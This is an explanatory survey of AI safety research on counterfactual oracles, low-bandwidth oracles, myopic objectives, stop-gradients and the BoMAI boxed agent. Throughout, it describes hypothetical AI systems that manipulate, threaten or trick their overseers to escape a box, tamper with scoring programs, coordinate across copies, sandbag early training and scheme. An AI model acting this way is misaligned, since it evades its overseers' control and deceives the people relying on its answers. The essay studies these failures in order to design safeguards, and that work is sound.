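# From Counterfactual Oracles to Myopia as a Property of Trained Systems

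## Oracles, episodes and the meanings of "myopic"

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Oracles appeal to researchers because they look easier to contain than systems that trade shares or run machinery, since a person decides whether to act on each answer. Myopia is a loose term for short-sightedness that developers would deliberately build into a system so that it does not choose its outputs to influence what happens later. Both are meant to get useful work from a capable system without giving it a reason to steer the people who use it.

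A line of work that began in 2017 with a proposal about how to reward oracles connects the two. By 2019 the people involved were asking more broadly whether developers can train a machine learning system to optimize only its current answer, and whether such training would also make the system's reasoning short-sighted.

### Why answering is already a way of acting

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the proposal in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They imagine an AI confined to a "box" with a single output channel, and assume for the sake of argument that the box is perfect. A risk remains because people read the AI's answers and act on them. A sufficiently knowledgeable oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more power, or give answers whose practical effects indirectly lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that weak manipulative oracles arguably exist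 already, in the form of news aggregators that show readers whatever confirms their views.

Nobody knows how hard it would be to manipulate people through answers alone, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case. In their model, the oracle picks one output from a list, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ plus *e*. The outputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ end the session, while *e* eventually leads to escape, which brings the highest possible reward. These assumptions guarantee that an oracle that maximises reward outputs *e*. The model is useful as a hard test because a design that stays safe even when such an output exists should also stay safe in milder cases.

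Escape is a danger only if the oracle has something to gain from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering design called Scientist AI, describes a subtler problem that arises even when an oracle only tries to predict correctly. Suppose everyone trusts an oracle, and it forecasts that a company's shares will collapse by evening. Holders sell, and the shares collapse. If it had forecast a quiet day, the day might have been quiet. When either forecast would come true once people read it, accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle gives, and its choice affects what happens to the company. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction.

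### A forecaster with one question a day

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. Suppose a grain merchant asks a forecasting system one question each morning about the day's trade. Each evening a program compares the answer with the outcome and gives the system a score from 0 to 10, called the reward. The system's policy is the rule it uses to turn the question, and any other information it has, into an answer. An episode is the period over which the program counts reward before starting the count again, which in this example is one day.

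Training changes the policy. The forecaster is a neural network, a function with very many adjustable values called weights. After each episode, the training program computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the score would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves the score. Over thousands of days, the weights move towards values that produce good answers.

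Today's answer may also influence tomorrow's question. The merchant normally asks hard questions, on which the best available answer earns 6 points on average. A deliberately bad answer earns only 4, but after a bad answer he loses confidence and asks an easy question the next morning, worth a sure 10. Two honest answers therefore earn 6 + 6 = 12 points on average, while a bad answer followed by an easy question earns 4 + 10 = 14.

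Whether the blunder earns more than honest answering depends on how the designer weights each day's reward. A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards by multiplying tomorrow's by γ and the next day's by γ². Over two days, honest answering is then worth 6 + 6γ and the blunder 4 + 10γ, so the blunder earns more whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0 only today's points count, and honest answering earns more, 6 points to 4. Ending the episode every evening has the same effect, because tomorrow's points then belong to a separate total. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post from early 2021, uses the label "time-limited myopic" for agents with a time discount rate of zero, by which it means γ = 0. In economics, a time discount rate of zero means the opposite, that the future gets full weight.

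The example is artificial, but something like it could arise in practice. *Non-myopia stories*, a November 2023 post, describes a hypothetical language model whose performance determines which documents it sees next in training. Such a model could improve its overall score by doing badly early on so that it receives easier documents later.

A one-day horizon does not rule out influence within the day. If the merchant bids according to the forecast, and his bids move the market, then a forecast of high prices can be self-fulfilling that same day. The forecaster is rewarded for this within the episode, so setting γ = 0 does not remove the reward. *Non-myopia stories* therefore distinguishes episodic myopia, which is indifference to what happens after the current training episode, from consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind predictor ignores every effect of its own prediction, including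 effects on the outcome it is predicting.

Designers can also be mistaken about where an episode ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, separates two meanings of the word. The "intuitive" episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers pick, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized" episode is the period over which training pressures the system to do well. If the gradients reflect only the first ten minutes after an action, a system can ignore everything later and training will not push it to stop. The merchant may call a day an episode, but whether a day is also the incentivized episode depends on the details of the training algorithm. Carlsmith warns that people conflate the two meanings and feel reassured without good reason.

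### What training rewards and what the system pursues

The limits discussed so far all apply to how a system is scored. Scores shape the system, but it need not aim at them. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for whatever the agent is internally trying to maximise. It similarly distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that the first might produce the second but does not guarantee it.

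A forecaster that aims to be right today and one that aims to have the best record over the next ten years will give the same answers and earn the same points, as long as a bad answer never leads to an easier question later. The gradient therefore doesn't favor either goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to collect gold coins. Before it is aware that other episodes exist, the goal "coins in this episode" and the goal "coins over all time" perform equally well. The second is a beyond-episode goal.

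Beyond-episode goals matter mainly because of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a system has worked out that it is in training, expects bad behaviour to lead to changes in its weights, and behaves well until it has more freedom. Carlsmith prefers the word "scheming" because he finds that "deceptive alignment" fails to distinguish several kinds of deception. He reserves "scheming" for systems that behave well in training to gain power for themselves or other AIs.

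Myopia is attractive because deception of this kind can be viewed as giving up reward now for reward later, and a system that does not value later reward has no incentive to do that. *Open Problems with Myopia* presents this argument in its opening paragraphs and spends most of the remainder on cases where the argument fails.

### Four places to put the limit

A designer who wants honest answers from the merchant's forecaster can intervene at four points.

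| Where the limit sits | What it means for the forecaster | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Points depend on today's answer alone, or only on answers that nobody reads | Myopic objective, myopic training |
| The learning update | Weights move in response to today's error, never because an answer made tomorrow's question easier | Stop-gradient |
| The system's own reasoning | The forecaster does not choose today's answer for the sake of later days | Myopic cognition |
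| The world it predicts | The question concerns a world in which the merchant never sees the forecast | Counterfactual prediction |

The rows are compatible. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle uses the first to achieve the last. It earns reward only for answers hidden from everyone, so it learns to predict a world in which nobody reads the answer.

*Partial Agency*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the learning update can ignore an answer's effect on later questions. Suppose the training program compares each answer only with its own day's outcome, and the forecaster blunders on Monday in a way that makes Tuesday's question easy. Monday's update moves the weights away from the bad answer. Tuesday's update strengthens the weights that produced an excellent answer to the easy question, but it gives no special credit to the weights that made the question easy. One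 can write the loss (the error that training reduces) as *L*(θ, θ), where θ stands for the weights. The first slot covers the quality of the answer to the question at hand, and the second covers the influence of answers on which questions arrive. Training follows the gradient through the first slot and ignores the second, which is the kind of block a stop-gradient creates. Reinforcement learning with γ above zero differs because it credits today's answer with reward that arrives later.

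The post acknowledges a gap in the argument. By chance, the same weights might both cause the easy question and answer it well, and Tuesday's update would then reinforce the blunder. The post considers this arrangement fragile because other weights that can answer the easy question are also reinforced on Tuesday, without being penalized on Monday, and should displace the manipulative ones over time. This is plausible, but the post describes its contents as very rough intuitions and lists a formal version of the argument among the open questions.

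Authors have used "myopia" for several rows of the table at once. *Partial Agency* treats "myopia", "stop-gradients" and "directionality" as three names for one cluster of phenomena. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the word for a property of the system's reasoning, but concedes that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic reasoning is. *Non-myopia stories* uses it to mean caring only about the current episode. Other definitions differed in the same way. One described an agent that considers only how best to answer the single question in front of it, and another described a learner whose training maximises only the next reward. One reader complained that a post that seemed meant to define the word had left them more confused. Its author replied about five months later that he had been using "myopia" to point at a cluster of ideas, and that he thought any definition, including his own, was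 too hasty.

Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion over "myopic". A myopic objective is a reward or training loss that gives no credit for anything after the current step or episode. Myopic cognition is reasoning inside the trained system that does not choose outputs for the sake of later steps or episodes. Whether a myopic objective produces myopic cognition is an open empirical and theoretical question, and much of the work since 2019 concerns it.

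### The line of work from 2017 to 2026

- **2017.** Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle, along with a second design that limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers and needs a reward that stops at each episode.
- **September 2019.** Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restated the first design in the terms of ordinary machine learning, and a commenter in the thread below Dai's post gave the name "non-myopia" to the problem of systems that optimise across episodes.
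- **Autumn 2019.** *Partial Agency* and its sequels moved attention from the reward to the learning update.
- **2020.** Krueger and colleagues tested on simple agents which training algorithms lead to sacrifices today for reward tomorrow, while Richard Ngo argued that a judge's estimate of later consequences can bring long-term planning back into short-term training.
- **Early 2021.** *Open Problems with Myopia* asked what short-sighted reasoning would have to be, and found decision theory in the way.
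- **2022 and 2023.** A series of posts proposed using language models as predictors and steering them by conditioning, that is, by supplying observations and asking what would follow.
- **November 2023.** Carlsmith examined how beyond-episode goals might arise even where training does not reward them.
- **January 2025.** *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combined short-sighted optimisation with a reward that reflects an overseer's far-sighted approval.
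- **February 2025.** *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* put forward Scientist AI, with explicit training against agency.
- **Summer 2026.** Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a formal safety argument for a predictor whose training never uses the downstream effects of its predictions as a reward signal, and credited earlier work on counterfactual oracles as an inspiration.
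- **September 2026.** *AI Safety* (2026) argued for placing that predictor inside a wider system of independent verification and operational controls.

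## The counterfactual oracle: reward only for answers nobody reads

People read most of the answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gives, but it earns reward only for the ones that stay hidden.

### The design step by step

Suppose an investor wants to know what a company will earn next year. One episode runs as follows.

1. The investor submits the question. It must have a true answer, *F*, that a program can look up later, such as a figure in the company's accounts.
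2. The oracle writes its own answer, *o*, to a store that no person can see.
3. A random device, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether an erasure happens. An erasure, written *E*, is the event in which the answer stays hidden from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the program sets the reward to zero, ends the episode and shuts the oracle down. Only then does the investor read the answer.
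5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The episode stays open until the accounts come out, and the program then compares *F* with *o* and pays the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*).

Here *I*_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. A simple choice for a numerical question is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

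To find the best answer, average the reward over both branches. The branch without an erasure contributes zero whatever the oracle answers, which leaves

𝔼(*R*) = *P*(*E*) · 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*),

where 𝔼 stands for expected value and *P*(*E*) for the chance of an erasure. That chance multiplies the expected reward of every answer by the same factor, so it cannot change which answer is best, even if erasures happen once in a thousand episodes. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem inside the world where nobody reads the forecast. Write *m* for 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the average outcome in that world. The expected squared error then splits in two:

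𝔼((*F* − *o*)² | *E*) = 𝔼((*F* − *m*)² | *E*) + (*m* − *o*)².

The first part is the variance of the outcome, which an unread answer cannot change. The second part is zero only when *o* = *m*, so the best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*).

The same formula also addresses the oracle's incentive to escape. In the worst-case model, the output *e* is a message that leads whoever reads it to release the oracle. If there is no erasure, someone reads *e*, but the program has already set the reward to zero and ended the episode. If there is an erasure, nobody reads *e*, and the program scores it as a forecast of the company's earnings, presumably a terrible one.

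The randomness gives the oracle a reason to answer well even in episodes where people read its answer, because it cannot tell them apart from the episodes where it is rewarded. If it knew in advance that the investor would read its answer, every possible answer would earn zero reward, and the reward would not favour the truth over *e*.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) restates the argument using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to influence part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to its reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward. A counterfactual oracle's reward is fixed at zero when people read the answer, which removes the second arrow. Hiding the answer during an erasure removes the first. The oracle may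 still gain from a different world in that case, but it has no way to bring one about. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) instead draw two parallel worlds, and the reward depends only on the one where nobody reads the answer.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies whose earnings respond to published forecasts, as they might if good news attracted investors. A company that would earn μ without a forecast earns 0.7μ + 0.6*x* once a forecast of *x* is published.

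Suppose a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published. If an oracle works this out and publishes 6, its forecast is wrong, because the company then earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If the oracle raises its next forecast to 7.8, the company earns 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 leads to earnings of about 9.53. Further updates bring the forecast closer to the point where it matches the outcome, *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5. By the ordinary oracle's measure, 10.5 is a perfect forecast, even though it is 4.5 above what the company would have earned without one.

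Armstrong and O'Rourke compared the average errors of a counterfactual oracle and a standard one over time. Measured against what the companies would have earned without a forecast, only the counterfactual oracle's error falls to zero. It learns only from erased episodes, in which this company's earnings stay at 6 whatever the oracle estimates. The standard oracle learns from outcomes that its own forecasts have shifted, so more data only moves its estimate closer to 10.5. The experiment confirms that the learning rule leads to the right number. It has little bearing on how a highly capable oracle would behave, because they wrote the market's response themselves and the oracle could only make estimates.

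The investor also has to remember that the 6 is a forecast of what the company will earn if nobody reads the forecast. Once she publishes it, the company will earn 7.8. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong conceded that such an answer may not mean anything real to the people who get it. For warnings, though, this is the right kind of answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a self-defeating prophecy. The oracle describes the disaster that would follow if nobody heard its answer, and people who do hear it can prevent the disaster.

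### Erasure and the episode do different jobs

Because the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, an answer can't influence its own reward by being read, but it can still influence later rewards. One early reader of the proposal imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message meant to get it released. However common erasures are, someone eventually reads the message and lets the oracle out, and it can then collect as much reward as it likes. An oracle that cares about its total reward over all time would do better with this plan than with honest forecasts.

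Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic. It is fixed before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that maximises its reward for this episode gains nothing from what people do after reading it. The reader then asked whether this amounted to assuming that the AI would play nice. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its utility function, so in theory they can define it to stop at the end of the episode. That is a fair answer for an agent whose designers specify its goals directly, but it leaves open how to get the same goals into a system that acquires them through training.

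Another reader suggested having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the present one. Armstrong thought this possible but unattractive. If the user asks *n* questions, the oracle must base its answers on a world in which *n* erasures occur in a row. Such a world is extremely unlikely. Its user may also behave very oddly after repeatedly asking questions and getting no answers, and the oracle's forecasts would reflect the consequences of that behaviour.

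### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read all its answers, with no erasure, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. Its safety comes from the list of permitted answers, which the designers keep short enough to be confident that each one is harmless.

*Contest* gives the example of a funder who has a million possible AI safety projects and cannot tell which would do best. The funder asks the oracle to name a team, funds that team along with another chosen at random, and after a year rewards the oracle if the team it named has done better. The judgement of which team did better can be entirely subjective. The funder could not ask a counterfactual oracle this question in quite the same form, because funding the named team requires reading the answer, which erasure prevents. Instead, the funder commits to backing two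 random teams whenever an erasure happens, and asks which team would most consistently beat the other one.

In the low-bandwidth design, the oracle still earns reward through the effects of its answer, and the list of allowed answers only limits what those effects can be. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call episodic reward "crucial" here. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers. Over two questions the oracle can send any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and nobody has checked those. An oracle whose reward ran across both questions could use its first answer to send half of a dangerous message. If its reward covers only the current question, it has no reason to give up reward now for a message it will complete later.

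Two oracles can produce the same problem even if neither optimizes for anything beyond its own episode. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and the user asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If the user can verify the first half on its own, they can avoid the problem by rewarding the first oracle and ending its episode before starting the second. If the user can't score either half until both have arrived, each oracle can contribute part of a message that releases them both before their rewards are settled. This design therefore works best for questions that break down into small pieces the user can check one at a time.

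Armstrong later compared the designs in a toy simulation. An oracle repeatedly forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and its forecast shifts the outcome. He made a forecast of 2.5 always have zero error, to represent cheating by tricking the user or hacking the set-up. He ran each of the first two oracles in the table 1,000 times, for 10,000 turns a run.

| Oracle | How it chose its forecast | Where it ended up |
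|---|---|---|
| Naive | Averaged all past outcomes and ignored its own influence | At 4, a self-confirming value, in 69.3% of runs; stuck at −5 in the rest |
| Low-bandwidth | Tried the 11 whole numbers and kept the best | At −2 or −3, in about half the runs each |
| High-bandwidth | Tried 101 values, a tenth apart, and kept the best | At 2.5, the planted cheat |
| Counterfactual | Averaged outcomes from erased turns only, about one turn in ten | At 1, the average outcome when its forecast never goes out |

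The naive oracle did worse after it had settled than while it was still learning. The low-bandwidth oracle avoided the cheat because the cheat was 2.5 and its list of permitted answers contained only whole numbers. The simulation is limited here because Armstrong knew where the cheat was when he drew up the list. A designer facing a real oracle would have to know that no permitted answer works as a cheat, even in situations the oracle might understand better than she does.

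A discussion under *Contest* shows how that could go wrong. One entrant proposed asking the oracle to pick the best action from a list written by humans, and rewarding it later according to how well things turned out. Another commenter replied with a scenario in which a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle would recommend a different action, which might look completely innocent, because a hostile AI that took control could set the oracle's reward to the maximum.

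### From an agent's reward to a training procedure

The 2017 paper describes an agent that already maximises a reward, and discusses which reward would make it safe. Two restatements in 2019 focused instead on how to train such a system.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had asked whether the design needed a reward at all, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a predictor would do. The system receives a stream of observations and forecasts the next one. Whenever an erasure occurs, a special symbol enters the record. The system's task is always to give the best forecast of the next observation on the assumption that the symbol has just appeared. If nothing leaks out, then for any possible observation *y*, any history *h* and any two forecasts *p* and *p*′,

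*P*(*y* | *h*, erasure, *p*) = *P*(*y* | *h*, erasure, *p*′).

The forecast doesn't affect what it forecasts, which makes the answer easier to interpret. A self-confirming forecast depends on where the feedback between forecast and outcome settles, which may be hard to work out. The counterfactual forecast describes what would have come next if nobody had seen it. Armstrong adds that one can ask for the forecast both with and without the assumed erasure and compare the two. For the company above, the answers would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap estimates how much influence the forecast has. Later proposals for steering language models also have a predictor assume some event, with erasure as one candidate.

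Four months later, Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restated the design in standard machine learning terms. In Dai's reading, "erasure" means that the current episode has been selected for training. In a selected episode, the system's answer stays hidden while the world produces the correct answer, called the label. A program then updates the system's weights according to the distance between the two. In every other episode, people use the answer and no learning takes place. The people or systems that produce the label may see the question but not the system's answer.

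In Armstrong and O'Rourke's original version, the oracle gets a reward of zero whenever someone reads its answer. An early reader pointed out that a learning system would then almost always receive zeros unrelated to accuracy, and might learn very slowly or learn the wrong thing. The formula shows that the best answer does not change, since *P*(*E*) only rescales the reward, but with one erasure per thousand episodes the useful signal is sparse. Dai suggested skipping the update in all the other episodes, which removes the misleading zeros but does not produce any more labels.

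*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an earlier Christiano post that Dai quotes, explains what the design adds to the ordinary practice of training a system on labelled data and then deploying it. Training data goes stale as the world changes, and it contains accidental patterns that fail in use. Christiano proposes to keep training during deployment on a random sample of real cases, drawn after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people rely on. He thought this was stricter than most applications need, and doubted that researchers would ever have to choose their training cases with a cryptographic random number generator. He valued it as a nearly watertight version that takes few extra resources, which he could reason about when imagining extremely capable systems.

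However, the guarantee rests on a sample of episodes. If a system gives a disastrous answer once in a million episodes and developers check one in a thousand, they will probably see the disaster in use before they see it in training. The design removes the training pressure towards such an answer, but it does not filter the answer out if it arises for another reason.

Once the subject was training, the argument had to change too. The 2017 argument is about incentives, and holds that the oracle will not manipulate because manipulation does not raise its reward. One commenter under *Contest* objected that this assumes a model that is trying to get a high reward. He wanted an argument about selection, showing that a suitable model exists and that training would find it. *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* reduces the counterfactual oracle to the rule that developers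 should never let a model's output influence its own training labels, then raises a similar doubt. A superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it had never met one in training. Whether it would give one depends on what training has made it aim at, which the rule about labels does not settle.

### Where the design breaks

The scorer has to be safe from the oracle. Dai first argued that it could be, because a program that measures the distance between a stored answer and an independent label gives the oracle little to attack. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion that the program is still a physical system in the same world as the oracle. He said the proposal therefore depends on making the program very hard to hack, and so has the same weakness as keeping an AI in a box.

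The exchange led Dai to change his mind. A model that minimises the true distance between answer and label behaves exactly like one that minimises the number the program prints, until one of them finds a way to tamper with the program. Even the model that minimises the true distance is unsafe if it can escape and alter the label. Dai concluded that developers would need a model that minimises the true distance while acting as if it could not influence the label, whether or not it can, which he called a rather unnatural kind of agent.

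Ambitious questions make the scorer harder to protect. One entry in *Contest* asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. Simple subtraction can't measure how closely a predicted post matches a real one, so the entrant suggested having a machine learning model rate their similarity, and acknowledged that the oracle might then produce text that attacks the rating model.

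The question also has to resolve while the answer is hidden. Some entrants had not understood how the oracles worked, so Armstrong reminded entrants that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer. Questions from a public forecasting site work well because each has a fixed date for settling it. Asking how best to keep the climate healthy for a century is a poor fit, since Everitt and colleagues note that waiting 100 years to reward a system is probably too slow to train it. The oracle also gets no reward for predicting a catastrophe that destroys the scoring equipment, so its failure to mention one could falsely reassure people.

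Each real erasure also leaves the user without an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by letting erasures happen only in the planning world, the model of events that the system uses to choose its answer. Users can then always read the answer, but safety now depends on how that internal model represents an unread answer.

Even an honest oracle can pass on something harmful. One entrant proposed that if an erasure happened, he would wait a week and then write the most useful message he could to his past self, based on that week's events. The oracle's task would be to predict this message. He warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message instead, and the oracle would accurately deliver it to people in the world where the takeover had not happened. Messages could come from much further ahead if users kept consulting oracles during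 an erasure, with each prediction containing the next. A partial remedy from the discussion is to use no oracles for *N* days after an erasure of an oracle that looks *N* days ahead. This prevents a chain of predictions, but a single prediction can still carry a hostile message.

The last condition is that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. Suppose the investor's answer is erased and she asks again. Now, whenever the first answer goes unread, she reads and publishes the second. If she allows herself one retry, the second oracle answers 6, and the first answers close to 7.8 because it correctly predicts the effect of publishing that 6. If she keeps asking until an answer is not erased, every oracle in the series is in the same position, and the only consistent forecast satisfies *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*. The answer is then 10.5 again, even though each oracle gives the answer its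 reward favors.

Other people's oracles can do the same damage without the investor's knowledge. A commenter on Dai's post described several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and independently choose at random when to hide its answers. When one group hides an answer, the others still publish theirs, so its oracle trains on a market that similar forecasts have already moved. It may then learn to reproduce the manipulative predictions its designers wanted to exclude. To prevent this, the groups would have to share a single random draw, so that all the oracles' answers are hidden at the same time. Deals between copies of an oracle are a further problem, which depends on how the copies reason about one another.

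## Objectives that stop at the end of an episode

Both of Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracles depend on a reward that ends with the episode. Designers can put the same limit on any system that learns from reward, including one that writes software or holds long conversations. In 2019, several researchers worked out what the limit would achieve in such systems.

### Two ways to cut the sum

A reinforcement learning agent picks actions to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it can expect from now on. With a discount factor γ, the return from step *t* is

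*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Setting γ to zero removes every term except the first and leaves *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ. Ending the sum with the episode leaves

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where *T* is the last step of the current episode.

Setting γ to zero and using the episodic sum are equivalent when an episode is one step long, as it was for the grain merchant's daily forecast, but they differ greatly for longer tasks. Suppose an agent takes ten steps to write a program and earns 1 point at the tenth if the program works. With γ at zero, the return from each of the first nine steps is 0 whatever the agent does, so training doesn't favor good early steps over bad ones. With the episodic sum, every step that leads to a working program has a return of 1. The agent still has to plan ahead, but only as far as the tenth step.

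Abram Demski, who also wrote *Partial Agency*, put such objectives into a single scheme in *Defining Myopia* (2019). For each decision *n*, the scheme assigns a weight to each reward *i*.

| Objective | Weight that decision *n* gives to reward *i* |
|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if *i* = *n*, otherwise 0 |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if both fall in the same episode, otherwise 0 |
| Exponential discounting | γ^(*i*−*n*) for rewards still to come |

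Demski suggests calling an objective myopic if no single list of weights could serve for every decision. Exponential discounting with γ above zero is not myopic in this sense. Multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same number doesn't change what it favours, so every decision can use the weight γ^*i* for the reward at step *i*. A point on Thursday is then worth the same number of Friday's points whether the decision is made on Monday or Tuesday. Under episodic myopia, with one episode a day, Tuesday's reward has no weight in Monday's decision and full weight in Tuesday's, so no single list works for both. By this definition, an agent with month-long episodes is myopic, while an agent with γ at 0.01 is not, although it ignores nearly everything beyond the next step.

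The post also corrects *Partial Agency* for treating "episodic" and "myopic" as one idea. In an episodic environment, nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next, so it loses nothing by ignoring later episodes. A myopic agent gives later episodes no weight when it chooses, even if its actions affect them and it remembers everything that has happened to it.

### Boxed Myopic AI

The most formal proposal of this kind, an agent with a long memory and a short horizon, comes from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worried that a capable enough reward maximiser does best by taking control of whatever supplies its reward and of anyone who might interfere. Drawing partly on earlier work on oracles, they designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent for which power over the outside world would be useless.

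BoMAI runs on a computer inside a sealed room, and a human operator sits in the room with it. An episode goes as follows.

1. The operator starts the episode and the door locks. While it is shut, no information can leave.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. When the operator presses the button to leave, the program first completes the episode, filling any remaining steps with blank observations and zero reward.
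4. The door opens. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until he leaves, and by then every reward for the episode is fixed. A plan to gain power outside might succeed, but it would not increase BoMAI's reward for the episode in which it chose the plan. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, whereas BoMAI's operator reads every answer and judges it himself. He can therefore set tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues say that he is there for this purpose and not as a safety measure.

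BoMAI can still increase its reward by influencing the operator while he is in the room. It has an incentive to give a convincing answer, which has to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless he gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think this threat would not be credible, because BoMAI could carry it out only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after he left.

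The argument so far concerns what would in fact be useful to BoMAI. But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it acts on what it has learned. It keeps a large set of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from actions, and updates their probabilities using everything that has happened in all its episodes. At the start of an episode it picks the most probable world-model and plans to maximise

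*V* = 𝔼(*r*₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ + … + *r*₍ᵢ,ₘ₋₁₎ | history),

the expected reward from step *j* of episode *i* to that episode's last step, numbered *m* − 1. In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead so that BoMAI can learn from them. These episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less left to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

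A world-model can predict well and still be dangerous. Suppose one model treats the reward as the number the operator types, and another treats it as the number stored in a memory cell. As long as nobody tampers with the cell, both predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience can't distinguish them. If BoMAI plans with the memory-cell model, it may have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the cell. The locked door doesn't remove that reason, which comes from what BoMAI takes its reward to be.

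Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior, the probabilities that BoMAI gives its world-models before it has seen any data. Each model has a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, for its calculations during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. A model's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and updating it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward can't do this, because it has to track those events as they happen. If that takes 20 extra cells, a β of one half makes the model about a million times less probable at the start, other things being equal. If both models predict equally well, that ratio stays the same however much data BoMAI sees.

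The safety theorem concerns benign world-models. A model is benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that this episode's actions have caused. The theorem states that

lim_{β→0} *P*(from some episode onward, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1.

Designers can bring the probability of eventual safety as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof assumes that a true model of the world is among those that start with nonzero probability. It also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the real world. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate, and a severe enough penalty eventually rules out, with high probability, any model that uses more memory than the true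 one. Accurate models that aren't benign use more memory by assumption, so BoMAI stops choosing them.

Nobody has proved the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for its general idea from a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning agents, where the better-performing agents used more memory in larger environments. They call this a proof of concept, and it is much weaker than a claim about every accurate program that could describe a room and the world around it. The theorem also does not specify the episode from which BoMAI is safe. For earlier episodes, they argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A harsher penalty presumably delays the point at which BoMAI becomes safe, since it also favours small, crude models that BoMAI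 must learn to reject.

BoMAI would also need far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues present it as theory that someone might later approximate. Even as theory, it shows that good behavior depends on much more than the objective. Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee that an agent in that situation will behave well.

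The room matters as much as the episodic objective, because an agent with the same objective and an internet connection could affect the outside world and collect the benefit before its episode ended. Carlsmith notes that a system that cares only about reward in the current episode might fake good behaviour or even try to escape to get that reward, especially if the episode is long. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a related problem with AIs that pursue things such as reward or deployment. Many of them would take little to satisfy, so a person or another AI trying to seize power could get their help by offering them what they want, perhaps without breaking into the project that runs them.

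### Influence that earns no credit

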